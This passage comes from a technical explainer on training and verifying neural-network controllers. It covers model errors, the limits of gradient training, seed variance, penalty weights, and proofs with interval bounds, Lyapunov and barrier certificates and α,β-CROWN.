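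Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, which uses the same penalised objective but no explorer, over three training runs per task. In a maze called PointMaze, success rose from 41.3% with CMIL to 100% with RECON. CMIL had collected little data on how to recover near one of the turns, where the agent's inertia could carry it into the wall. Success at closing a faucet rose from 30% to 70%, but success at pressing a handle fell from 75% to 70%. RECON also uses the learned model to estimate whether a state is recoverable, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates need to become more reliable, especially far from the existing data.

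### Short plans and replanning

Prediction errors accumulate over a plan, so engineers often limit its length. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of all later reward. Spieler and Behnke found that longer plans or more rounds of optimisation worsened performance on some tasks, possibly because the model was inaccurate over the longer horizon.

Very short plans do not account for delayed consequences. In the same study, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 591 on a simulated running task, whereas Dreamer, which uses its policy network without planning, scored 751. Adding an estimate of later reward reduces this problem but gives the optimiser another learned function to exploit. Spieler and Behnke cite evidence that TD-MPC2's estimates are too high.

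Replanning limits how long the controller acts on a wrong prediction. The controller carries out the first action, or the first few, then measures the real state and computes a new plan from there. This works well against disturbances and small errors, but each new plan uses the same model. In the opening example, the controller replans at every step, and the state still grows by 60% each time.

### Correcting the model with new data

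New data can correct the model itself. In the opening example, data from the controller's first step is enough, because the controller's action differs from the operator's and only the true plant fits the data from both.

A nonlinear plant usually takes several rounds, because after each correction the optimiser may find a different error elsewhere. Chen and colleagues give a bound that explains why the data should come from the new controller. If rewards lie between −R and R, the predicted and actual values of a controller differ by at most

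2γR/(1 − γ)² × average model error,

where the average is over the states and actions that this controller visits on the real plant, and total variation again measures the error. A log from another controller may say little about that average. Even with the right data the bound is loose. For γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800R, while the two values can never differ by more than 200R, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below about 1%.

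Collecting this data has the same drawback as DAgger, since it means running a flawed controller on the real plant. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to compare two predicted trajectories and say which is more physically plausible. The model assigns each trajectory a log-likelihood ℓ, and training adjusts the model so that

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

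matches the answers. RENEW mostly asks about trajectories that start where an ensemble of models disagrees. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were random.

The answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, not a planner's performance. Each answer carries little information. Without the targeted questions, a model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match the error of one trained on 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. The method is meant for obvious mistakes, such as an agent passing through a wall. A person comparing two predicted temperature curves would probably not notice that the model overstates a valve's effect by 10%.

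## What numerical training leaves unsolved

Even with a large and varied training set, success depends on whether some setting of the weights can perform the task, whether the data determine the right function, and whether the training algorithm finds it. A very small network shows how one of these conditions can hold while another fails.

A cooling valve should open in proportion to a tank's excess temperature x and stay shut when the tank is below its set point, so the ideal law is u = max(0, x). An engineer has noise-free records of this law, but all of them come from hot days, when x is positive. The engineer fits a network with one ReLU neuron and one weight:

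u = max(0, wx).

The data are enough to identify the perfect network, which has w = 1, because no other value of w fits the records. If training starts from w = −0.1, however, the network returns zero at every recorded state, and it still does if w changes slightly. The loss is therefore flat around that value, so the algorithm has no slope to follow and w never changes. If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of training runs fail.

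Universal approximation theorems show only that a good network exists. The classical version guarantees that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to within any positive tolerance at every point. The theorem does not involve training data or a training algorithm, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular training run will produce such a network.

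### What gradient training can miss

Gradient training repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇Lₙ(θ),

where the gradient ∇Lₙ lists the slope of the training loss with respect to each parameter, and the learning rate η sets the step size. For a convex loss, whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, every local minimum is also the global one. The loss of a neural network is usually not convex. When training stalls, the engineer knows that no small change would help much, but a distant setting might be far better.

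The same problem arises when a controller plans its actions through a learned dynamics model. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note that gradient descent is fast for this kind of planning but typically finds only a local minimum. Their software also computes a guaranteed lower bound on the cost of any plan. If the best plan found has a cost of 12 and the bound is 11.5, no other plan can improve on it by more than 0.5.

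Ordinary training does not provide a bound on the best achievable value. A squared error has one because it cannot be negative, so a training loss of 10⁻⁶ is within 10⁻⁶ of the best possible. With a reward or a fuel cost, the engineer seldom knows the best achievable value.

### Trained networks compared with approximation theory

In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) measured how far trained networks fall short of the accuracy that theory allows. They trained ReLU networks on noise-free values of known functions, mostly at up to about 1,000 random points, and averaged each result over 20 trials with fresh points. They stopped training once the loss fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, or after 50,000 epochs. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which fits a weighted sum of about 3,000 polynomials and favours solutions where most of the weights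 are close to zero. Finding these weights is a convex problem, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

One of their test functions has eight inputs and is very smooth:

exp[−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64].

The trained networks never got beyond three correct digits, whereas compressed sensing reached nearly eight. The stopping rule may explain part of this gap. Its tolerance, a mean squared error of 5 × 10⁻⁷, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0007, which is roughly three digits for a function with values near 0.9. However, Adcock and Dexter also trained some networks in higher-precision arithmetic with a tolerance of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which would permit about seven digits, and those networks typically could not get past four.

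This function suits polynomials unusually well. On a less smooth function of eight inputs, the best networks had about one-fifth the error of compressed sensing. On a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, compressed sensing did not converge with two or more inputs. The networks did better, but never achieved more than two digits of accuracy.

A network with only five non-zero weights can approximate the step much more closely on average by replacing the jump with a steep ramp. To reach a root-mean-square error of 0.01, this network needs a weight of about 10,000. Adcock and Dexter started training with weights near zero and a learning rate of 0.001, which then decreased, and the weights never grew that large. They suggest that their training method may be unable to reach such solutions.

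Some networks met the loss tolerance but were still badly wrong. One with 20 hidden layers of 200 neurons had a narrow spike near x = 0.2334, although its training data contained no noise. With 800 neurons per layer, spikes appeared throughout the domain. The algorithm computes the loss only at the training points, so spikes between those points do not increase it.

### Limits on any training algorithm

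These failures might be due to the particular algorithms used, but some theorems apply to every algorithm. Berner and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that training can be NP-complete for certain architectures. In their example, the task is to decide whether any weights let a network of three neurons, each with only two possible outputs, fit a given set of examples. An algorithm that always did this in time bounded by some power of the problem's size could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found such a method.

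This theorem concerns the computing time needed to fit data that are already available. The sampling bounds of Berner and colleagues hold even with unlimited computing time. The theorem is a worst-case result, so the data from a particular plant may be easy to fit. Berner and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that in some cases no fast algorithm can achieve a small average error, even if it can choose its own noise-free samples. That proof relies on unproven assumptions from cryptography.

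Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, ask why training algorithms find unstable networks when stable ones exist. They study how to recover an unknown vector x from measurements y = Ax + e, where A describes the sensors, e is noise, and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. Medical scanners solve problems of this kind, as do state estimators with too few sensors. A standard method is to find a vector that fits the measurements and whose entries have a small sum of absolute values.

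A case with two unknowns shows how an algorithm can fail at this. Suppose the only measurement is

a·x₁ + b·x₂ = 1,

with a and b close to 1, and the task is to minimise |x₁| + |x₂|. If a is larger than b, the answer is close to (1, 0). If b is larger, it is close to (0, 1). If they are equal, every point on the line between those two answers is equally good.

The algorithm can read any number of digits of a and b, but it must eventually stop. If all the digits it has read agree, a later digit could still make either (1, 0) or (0, 1) the only correct answer, and whatever the algorithm returns is at least about 0.7 away from one of them. A network that gives the right answer exists in every case, but the algorithm cannot always identify it. Solved examples do not help if they come from the same rounded numbers.

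For any whole number K above 2, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of problems where a network with K correct digits always exists but no algorithm can reliably compute it. Even a randomised algorithm cannot guarantee a success rate above 50%. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but the amount of training data it needs has no upper limit. Reaching K − 2 digits may take only one training example.

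Two kinds of network were tested on small problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements, using 8,000 training samples. For K = 3, their errors were 0.0030 and 0.0026, so both were accurate to two digits but not three. Reducing the maximum input error from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ made no difference.

Colbrook and colleagues built these classes so that algorithms would fail on them, and none is a control problem. They also give an algorithm that produces stable and accurate networks under conditions that medical imaging typically satisfies. But a controller can face a similar tie. When an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right may be equally good, and a smooth network that averages the two will steer into the obstacle.

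*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) gives a related result for classifiers. For many simple problems, training a ReLU network of fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a certain shallow network. That theorem concerns the weights, which matter less for control than the function they compute. The plant responds only to that function, and different weights can compute nearly the same one.

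### Variation between random seeds

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Changing only the seed produces a different controller.

In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced identical policies with a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7%. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the result may still be poor.

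*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from recorded data, describes its variation between random seeds as small. Its average variances of 0.001 to 0.006 correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in the success rate. Differences of that size may be unimportant when comparing algorithms, but an operator would notice a controller that failed in 8 more of every 100 attempts.

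Results can also vary more between seeds than between methods. In one simulated running task, *LRT-Diffusion* (2025) compared a new method with a baseline and found an average change in return of −6.72%, with a standard deviation of 22.05 percentage points across seeds, so the method that looked better depended on the seed.

An average over many tests can hide this variation. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) trained a policy to move a violin-type bow so that the string keeps its normal, regular vibration. Across five seeds and ten starting conditions, the policy succeeded in 77.5% of control steps. The spread was only 1.3 points between the seed averages, but 19.4 points between the averages for the starting conditions. In a larger set of tests with 20 seeds, which averaged only three starts per figure, the typical standard deviation between seeds was 10.3 points.

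Testing on real machines adds further noise. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested learned policies on a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. When he tested the same trained network twice on ten ball placements, the results differed by two successes on average. A difference of 20 percentage points between networks trained with different random seeds could therefore be due to measurement noise alone.

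Adcock and Dexter used the same seed for the starting weights of all their networks, so the variation between their 20 trials does not include the effect of changing those weights. Because of this effect, safety tests of a controller in service apply only to one particular set of weights, and the engineer has to test again after retraining, even on the same data.

### When the lowest loss breaks the limit

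Engineers often add a safety requirement to training as a penalty. The weight on that penalty determines how large a performance gain is needed to offset a given violation.

Suppose a reaction runs best at 65°C but its vessel must never exceed 60°C. A controller chooses the temperature T, and training minimises

J(T) = (T − 65)² + λ·max(0, T − 60)².

The first term is the tracking cost and the second penalises violations. Above 60°C, the slope of J is 2(T − 65) + 2λ(T − 60), which is zero at

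T = 60 + 5/(1 + λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Temperature with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65°C |
| 1 | 62.5°C |
| 9 | 60.5°C |
| 99 | 60.05°C |

The minimum is above the limit for every finite λ because the squared penalty is almost flat near 60°C, while each extra degree still lowers the tracking cost. This loss is convex and training can find its global minimum, so a better optimiser would only find the unsafe temperature more precisely.

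A very large weight also slows training. With λ = 999, the loss is so steep above 60°C that the learning rate must stay below 0.001 for the temperature to settle. At that rate, training from 50°C takes about 550 steps to reach 60°C.

Penalising the violation itself instead of its square can remove the problem. With the penalty μ·max(0, T − 60), the minimum is at exactly 60°C if μ is at least 10, because the penalty then rises at least as fast as the tracking cost falls. If μ is 8, the minimum is at 61°C. In a real plant, the engineer usually doesn't know how large μ has to be.

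Averaging the penalty over batches makes its weight, μ, harder to choose. Suppose the 60°C limit applies only to one batch in 100, which contains a heat-sensitive ingredient, and the controller cannot tell which batch it is. The average penalty is 0.01μ·max(0, T − 60), so μ must be at least 1,000. The earlier weight of 10 would put the temperature at 64.95°C. The rarer a dangerous condition is in the training data, the larger its penalty weight has to be. The engineer can lower the tracking target to 55°C to leave a margin, but then every batch runs more slowly.

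### Zero loss on a safety condition

Even a penalty that has fallen to zero shows only that the condition holds at the sampled states. Li and colleagues describe the standard requirement for a Lyapunov function V. It must be zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else in the domain, and every step of the closed loop from any other state must reduce it. Training typically replaces this requirement with an average over n sampled states,

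(1/n) · sum of max(0, V(x⁺ᵢ) − V(xᵢ)),

where x⁺ᵢ is the state one step after xᵢ. Engineers often add a small margin as well.

This average can be zero even when the origin is unstable. One example is the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with the overfitted law u = −0.2x + 0.01 sin(50x), using V(x) = x² and 20 training states at ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on up to ±1. From each training state, the next state is closer to zero, so V falls and the loss is exactly zero. But V rises from every non-zero state between about −0.0425 and 0.0425, and the origin is unstable. The gradient is also zero, so the algorithm changes nothing. If the 20 states were drawn at random, all of them would still fall outside that band about 42% of the time.

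### How far better training narrows the gap

Many of these failures depend on the training method, which engineers can often improve. In one of Adcock and Dexter's tests, none of 20 networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent reached the loss tolerance within 50,000 epochs. All 20 reached it in under 14,000 epochs with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

In Cowling's robot experiments, the choice of which weights to train mattered even more. He used the same pretrained network, π0.5, and the same sets of demonstrations in both cases. Training 2.7 million weights gave 4 successes in 110 attempts, and training 693 million gave 130 in 200. The smaller set of weights may have been unable to represent a good controller, so the comparison doesn't prove that the optimiser was at fault.

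Larger networks reach a low training loss more easily. *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (2022) cites proofs that gradient descent can find a global minimum when a network has many more parameters than the data require. If the valve network is enlarged to a sum of ten neurons, training fails completely only if all ten weights start negative, which happens on average once in 1,024 runs.

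The neurons that start with negative weights never change during training, and they open the valve on cold days. With random starting weights that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the network opens the valve at x = −1 to an average of 40% of the correct opening at x = 1. The larger network nearly always fits the records, but the records no longer determine what it does for inputs outside them.

Adcock and Dexter's results also give a reason not to simply add neurons. On the smooth eight-input function, the error of the wider and deeper networks diverged, and the most accurate networks had between 1,000 and 100,000 parameters. Adcock and Dexter prove that a network designed to imitate polynomials can match compressed sensing on smooth functions, given a suitable training procedure. Such a network would share the weaknesses of polynomials, including poor accuracy on a step function.

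Constrained training adjusts the penalty weight μ automatically. In the reactor example, the algorithm can start with μ = 0, find the best temperature for that weight, add the remaining violation to μ and repeat. The temperature goes from 65°C to 62.5°C, 61.25°C and 60.625°C, halving the violation each time. It gets closer to the 60°C limit but is still slightly above it whenever training stops.

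*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for safe reinforcement learning on eight simulated tasks, with 500 million training steps and usually ten seeds. One method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, and others adjust the penalty or restrict each policy update. No method was best across all the tasks.

These methods limit the expected total cost of an episode, and in the study a policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. If each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1, a policy that speeds for 20 steps in every episode counts as safe. A limit of zero would rule out violations in principle. But even if all 128 test episodes had no violations, the counting argument for random trajectories would still allow a violation in about one new episode in 129.

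## Proving a trained controller safe

Even 128 test episodes without a violation cover only the starting states the engineer happened to draw. A formal verifier bounds what a controller can do from every state in a region. It treats the network as a fixed function with known weights and does not use the training data, the loss or the random seed, so a proof holds however the engineer trained the network. An overfitted network may fail the check, but if it passes, it has the required property throughout the region, including at states far from any training example.

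A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no decision. If the verifier is sound, any property it reports as proved holds under the stated assumptions. When it returns no decision, the property may be false, or it may be true but the calculation was too coarse to prove it.

### Interval bounds by hand

Take a controller with two ReLU neurons and a simple plant:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t)

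The engineer wants to prove that a state between −1 and 1 stays there. The two neurons together compute u = −x, so each step halves the state, and the true range of the next state is [−0.5, 0.5]. In a large network nobody can simplify the formula like this, so the verifier works through it one operation at a time. The simplest method, interval propagation, keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

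1. If x is in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) is in [0, 1].
2. The same holds for ReLU(−x), so u is in [−1, 1].
3. Then 0.5u is in [−0.5, 0.5], and x + 0.5u is in [−1.5, 1.5].

The result is correct but does not prove the controller safe, because [−1.5, 1.5] extends beyond [−1, 1]. The computed interval is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every possible next state and also some impossible ones. Interval propagation includes the impossible states because it treats x and u as independent. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 1 together, but this controller returns u = −1 at x = 1.

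Splitting the region at zero removes enough of this error. For x in [0, 1], the second neuron returns zero, so u is in [−1, 0] and the next state is in [−0.5, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], u is in [0, 1] and the next state is in [−1, 0.5]. Both ranges lie inside [−1, 1]. The same argument applies to every later step, so the state never leaves [−1, 1].

### Branch-and-bound

A stricter property needs more splits. Suppose the next state must lie in [−0.6, 0.6]. On a piece [a, b] of the positive half, interval propagation gives the range from a − 0.5b to b − 0.5a. Branch-and-bound computes this range for each piece and halves only the pieces that fail:

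| Piece | Range of the next state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | split |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.5] | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.75] | split |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.125, 0.5] | proved |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.25, 0.625] | split |
| [0.75, 0.875] | [0.3125, 0.5] | proved |
| [0.875, 1] | [0.375, 0.5625] | proved |

Four pieces cover the positive half, and by symmetry four more cover the negative half. Halving every piece equally would have taken 16.

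The procedure can run forever even when the property is true. Here the next state never exceeds 0.5, but the upper limit computed for the piece from x = a to x = 1 is 1 − 0.5a, which is above 0.5 however short the piece is. Verifiers therefore have a time limit and return no decision if they reach it.

### Linear bounds

A tighter method bounds each quantity by straight lines in x instead of by two numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z can range from l to h, with l below zero and h above it. Then

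αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the two neurons in the example satisfy

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

−x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

for every x in [−1, 1]. An upper bound on u combines the lower line for the first neuron, which has a negative weight, with the upper line for the second:

u ≤ −x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5 − 1.5x.

Adding the plant gives

x + 0.5u ≤ 0.25x + 0.25 ≤ 0.5.

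The matching lower bound is −0.5, so this method finds the exact range without any split. It does better than plain intervals because it keeps x as a variable until the last step, so the controller's −0.75x cancels most of the plant's x. With α = 0 the range would be [−1, 1], which is looser but still proves the original property.

In a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last layer with one of its two lines, writes the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. This gives a single linear function that lies below (or above) the output throughout the region, and its extreme value is at a corner of the region. Li and colleagues note that one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

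Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these bounds with branch-and-bound. The α refers to tuning the slopes of the lower lines, and the β to splitting individual neurons into their active and inactive cases. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards larger violations from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds once for the whole region and starts splitting if they are too loose. It can split a region along the input variable that contributes most to the looseness, estimated as the slope of the linear bound times the region's width in that direction. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Other verifiers treat the network as an exact system of constraints and search for a solution that violates the property, but Li and colleagues report that these methods typically scale poorly.

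### The network alone and the closed loop

The second step of the hand calculation showed that u is in [−1, 1]. This bound depends only on the network, and it would be enough to show that the controller respects an actuator's limits, but not that the closed loop is safe. If the plant were x(t+1) = x(t) + 3u(t), the same network would give x(t+1) = −2x(t), and the state would double in size at every step. A closed-loop check has to include the plant's equations, as the third step did. In α,β-CROWN, the engineer can enter the controller and the plant as one formula.

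Sometimes a mathematical argument shows that if the network alone has a certain property, the whole control loop is safe. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, found such a property for a controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours, the network receives the drug's concentration in the blood, c, along with the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons.

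In their model of the body, a dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which its effect declines. The height of the peak is K times the dose, where K depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume through which it spreads. The required property is

c + K · dose ≤ C_safe

for every permitted patient and every c from zero to the safe limit, C_safe. If doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the drug from earlier doses can only decline while the new dose takes effect. The total therefore stays below C_safe until the next dose, when the same argument applies again. This covers any number of doses.

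Sirman and colleagues divided the work between two programs. Marabou, a network verifier, checked the inequality, which uses the network only once. Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, verified that the whole treatment is safe if the inequality holds. The Rocq proof holds for any rates of absorption and elimination, but Marabou has to check the network for one set of rates at a time.

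The proof only rules out overdoses. A network that prescribed almost no drug would also pass, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients. Their formal definition of the total concentration counts only the controller's doses, not any drug in the blood before treatment began. The same argument would cover that drug if its concentration were already falling and the controller measured the full total.

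### Several steps ahead

Without such a shortcut, the engineer can apply one-step bounds repeatedly. The calculation starts with a box X₀ that contains all permitted starting states, then finds a box X₁ that contains every state the loop can reach in one step, a box X₂ that contains every state it can reach from X₁ in one more step, and so on. These boxes over-approximate the reachable set, so if none of them contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for that many steps. For a plant that moves continuously, the calculation must also cover the states between controller updates.

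The error usually grows with the number of steps. Consider a loop that oscillates as it settles. At each step, its state (p, q) turns through 45° about the origin and moves 20% closer to it:

p(t+1) = 0.566(p(t) − q(t))

q(t+1) = 0.566(p(t) + q(t))

The possible starting states form a square in which p and q each lie between −1 and 1. After one step the square is smaller and tilted, and the smallest upright box around it extends from −1.13 to 1.13 in both directions. This box includes corners that the loop cannot reach, but the next step treats them as possible states, so the box grows by 13% at every step. The loop converges, and after eight steps its true states fill a square from −0.17 to 0.17, while the computed box extends from −2.7 to 2.7.

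The dynamics can amplify the errors too. If every step adds a new error of δ and multiplies the existing error by up to L, then the total after T steps can reach

δ(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

For δ = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the total is 0.016 after 10 steps, 1.2 after 50 and 138 after 100. When L is below 1, the total never exceeds δ/(1 − L).

A better shape, such as a zonotope, reduces the error. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Its sides can be slanted, so it turns with the oscillating state and gives the exact reachable set in this example. A ReLU layer or a non-linear plant still makes it larger than the exact set. Splitting the set into pieces also reduces the error, but the number of pieces can multiply from step to step.

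Despite these growing errors, tools that propagate reachable sets can prove a loop safe for unlimited time if the computed sets stop growing. Sirman and colleagues write that the errors put such guarantees out of reach, which is too pessimistic for these loops. If all the states computed for one step lie within those computed for the step before, later steps add no new states, and the loop stays safe for ever. Splitting at zero established this for [−1, 1] in the first example. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, proved five cruise controllers safe for unlimited time in the same way.

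### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate keeps errors from accumulating because the verifier has to check only one step. For the oscillating loop, let V = p² + q², the squared distance from the origin. Each step multiplies V by 0.64, so every trajectory converges to the origin. Computing boxes for twenty steps would not have shown this.

V is a Lyapunov function, since it is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere and falls at every step. Write g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop, and let the resting state be the origin. Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction,

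V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so the state approaches the origin. In the example, κ = 0.36.

This condition has to hold throughout a set that the loop never leaves, and a box is often not such a set. For example, the oscillating loop takes the corner (1, 1) to (0, 1.13), which is outside the box, even though V falls. The loop does stay inside the disc of states with V below 1. The verifier works with boxes, so Li and colleagues have it check that for every x in the box, either V(x) is at least some threshold ρ, or both V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is then the part of the box where V is below ρ.

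Near the origin, V(x) and V(g(x)) both approach zero, and even slightly loose bounds can hide the difference between them. Engineers therefore often allow a small tolerance or exclude a small neighbourhood of the origin. In a continuous-time version, Li and colleagues prove that every trajectory from the larger region enters this neighbourhood in finite time and stays there.

A barrier certificate proves safety without proving convergence. For a loop that evolves continuously as dx/dt = f(x), the function B must satisfy

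B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state

B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The last expression is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. Because it is negative wherever B is zero, B cannot go from negative to positive along any trajectory. Suppose a controlled temperature follows dT/dt = −0.1(T − 30), starts between 20°C and 40°C and must never exceed 60°C. The function B = T − 50 is at most −10 at the start and above 10 in the unsafe range. At 50°C the temperature falls at 2°C per unit of time, so all three conditions hold. The proof does not establish where the temperature settles, and it would also work for a loop that settled at 45°C.

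A valid certificate may exist even if V = p² + q² or B = T − 50 fails. Engineers therefore often train a neural network to serve as V or B, sometimes together with the controller.

### Training on counterexamples

Zero loss on sampled states does not prove that the certificate conditions hold throughout the domain, as the overfitted law with 20 training states showed. Counterexample-guided training therefore passes each trained candidate to a verifier, which checks the conditions at every state in the domain. If the verifier finds a state that violates them, training resumes with that state added to the data.

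The method is sound because it returns a certificate only after the verifier proves it valid over the whole domain. Poor training data can delay that proof but cannot cause the method to accept a false certificate. A gradient search for counterexamples cannot replace the final verification, because a violation may exist even if the search finds none.

This alternation may never end. Consider again the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with V = x² and the law

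u = −0.2x + a·sin(50x),

and let training adjust a, starting from 0.01. The verifier might return x = 0.02, which the loop takes to 0.0244, so V rises. Training then reduces a until V no longer rises there, which happens at about 0.00475. But the origin is stable only if a is below 0.004, so V still rises at states closer to zero. If the next counterexample is x = 0.01, training stops at 0.00417, and after x = 0.005 it stops at 0.00404. Whichever violating state the verifier returns, the smallest correction that removes it leaves a slightly above 0.004, and new violations remain nearer the origin.

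A margin solves the problem here. If training requires V to fall by 10% at each stored state while the verifier requires only that it fall, the counterexample at x = 0.02 lowers a to 0.0035, and V then falls everywhere except at the origin. A margin doesn't help if the chosen network cannot represent any valid certificate, or if the verifier runs out of time on a valid one. Li and colleagues add that the method usually needs a carefully chosen starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify.

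#### Certificates that allow for disturbances

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, trained certificates on counterexamples for a pendulum that a motor must hold upright. A disturbance of up to 10% of the motor's maximum torque acts on the pendulum. V then cannot fall at every step, because the disturbance can push the state away from rest. They require instead that the state never leave a certified region and that

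V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ sum over K steps of [γ²|d|² − |e|²],

where d is the disturbance, e is the pendulum's deviation from upright rest and γ is a chosen constant. A loop with this property is dissipative. If the pendulum starts at rest, V(x(0)) is zero and V(x(K)) cannot be negative, so the sum of the squared deviations is at most γ² times the sum of the squared disturbances.

The paper derives a baseline method that uses linear matrix inequalities. It replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the limit on the motor's torque with simpler quadratic bounds, which are loose but make the calculation very fast. α,β-CROWN works with the sine and the torque limit directly. The next table gives the area of the certified region in the plane of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

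| Method | Certified area | Compared with baseline | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 1 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 51.2 | 9 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained certificate | 10.8 | 67.5 | 36 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained certificate and controller | 12.5 | 78.1 | 32 min |

Most of the improvement came from the verifier. The second row uses the same controller and V as the baseline, but its region is 51 times larger. Training both the certificate and the controller enlarged that region by 52%. The final bounds were fairly tight, because α,β-CROWN certified an area of 12.5 out of the 13.1 in which the gradient search found no violation.

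In a second experiment, the motor's actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%, in a way unknown to the engineer. The certified area was 0.80 with the baseline, 6.0 before training, and 8.1 after training, or 10.2 times the baseline. The total time was 115 minutes. Both experiments simulated a pendulum with two state variables, controlled by a small network that also had two state variables.

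### Training on whole sets

Counterexamples are single states, so each one corrects the network only in its own neighbourhood. Certified training instead uses the verifier's bounds in the loss. Li and colleagues divide the domain into boxes, compute a guaranteed lower bound for the required inequality on each box, and adjust the network to raise the bounds that are negative. This works because the linear bounds are differentiable functions of the weights. If a box's bound stays negative, the algorithm splits the box. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, verification was five times faster after this training than after training on counterexamples.

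Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, go further and use a loss that is zero only if the certificate is valid. At every training iteration, the algorithm passes entire sets of states through the network as zonotopes and adds up three penalties:

max(0, ε − guaranteed minimum of B on the unsafe set)

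max(0, guaranteed maximum of B on the starting set)

sum over pieces of max(0, ε + guaranteed maximum of ∇B · f on the piece).

Here ε is a small positive number that enforces the strict inequalities. The pieces in the last line together cover every state where B is zero. These states change whenever the weights change, so the algorithm finds them again at each iteration by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding pieces on which the bounds rule out B = 0. If all three penalties are zero, the three barrier conditions hold at every state.

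The team tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random starting networks for each. Training reached zero loss in every run. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in every run on ten of the systems but in only 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on nine systems. On one of these, with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL took 47.7. But on a two-variable system with exponential terms, it took 19.0 seconds, while FOSSIL took 0.1.

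Those results depend on choosing a suitable network for each system. Further tests on three of the systems used three network designs and four ways of splitting the state space, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. On a linear system with four variables, a network with a single linear layer always succeeded, while two deeper networks succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on how the state space was split. On the system with exponential terms, the single-layer network never succeeded within 10,000 epochs, and the best of the other combinations reached 90%. When training fails to reach zero loss, the engineer cannot tell from the loss alone whether the system is unsafe, the network is unsuitable or the bounds are too loose.

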